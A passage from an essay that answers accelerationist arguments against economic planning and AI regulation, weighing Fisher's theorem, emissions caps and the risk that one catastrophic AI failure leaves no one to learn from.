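Accelerationists object more broadly to putting anyone in charge of how an economy develops. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that regulators rely on crude models of how people will respond, which usually capture only the most direct effects, and that society is too chaotic for such models. It also argues that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and that the whole system fails if the people at the top are corrupt.

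Verdon and bayeslord add that planners suppress useful variation. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. Similarly, if every bakery has to use the same oven, nobody finds out whether another kind bakes better bread.

This is a good argument against Soviet planning, and against having a regulator approve each new AI product based on its expected effect on welfare. It also supports the UN group's decision to let countries adapt its dashboard. But Fisher's theorem is about fitness, which for a company means roughly the ability to survive and grow. If the potter without a smoke filter undercuts her rivals, variation and competition will spread her method faster.

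Some limits also leave people free to choose how to meet them. The American cap on sulfur emissions let power companies decide how to comply, so Congress needed to know much less than a planner choosing a method for every plant would have. A single number like energy use is also a very crude model of human welfare, so anyone who distrusts crude models should also hesitate to maximize it.

A weaker reply from O'Neill and colleagues is that advanced AI might one day solve the calculations that defeated central planners. But a planner who could calculate faster still wouldn't know what people want, since people often find out only by choosing. AI planning would also make corruption at the top more dangerous, and it fits badly with their preference, in the same paper, for AI that serves as a tool and for spreading authority among many institutions.

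Variation is most valuable when failures are small and others can learn from them. A bad bakery closes, and its customers go elsewhere. If one company's experiment could kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, so the case for letting every company try its own approach is weakest for the most powerful AI systems.
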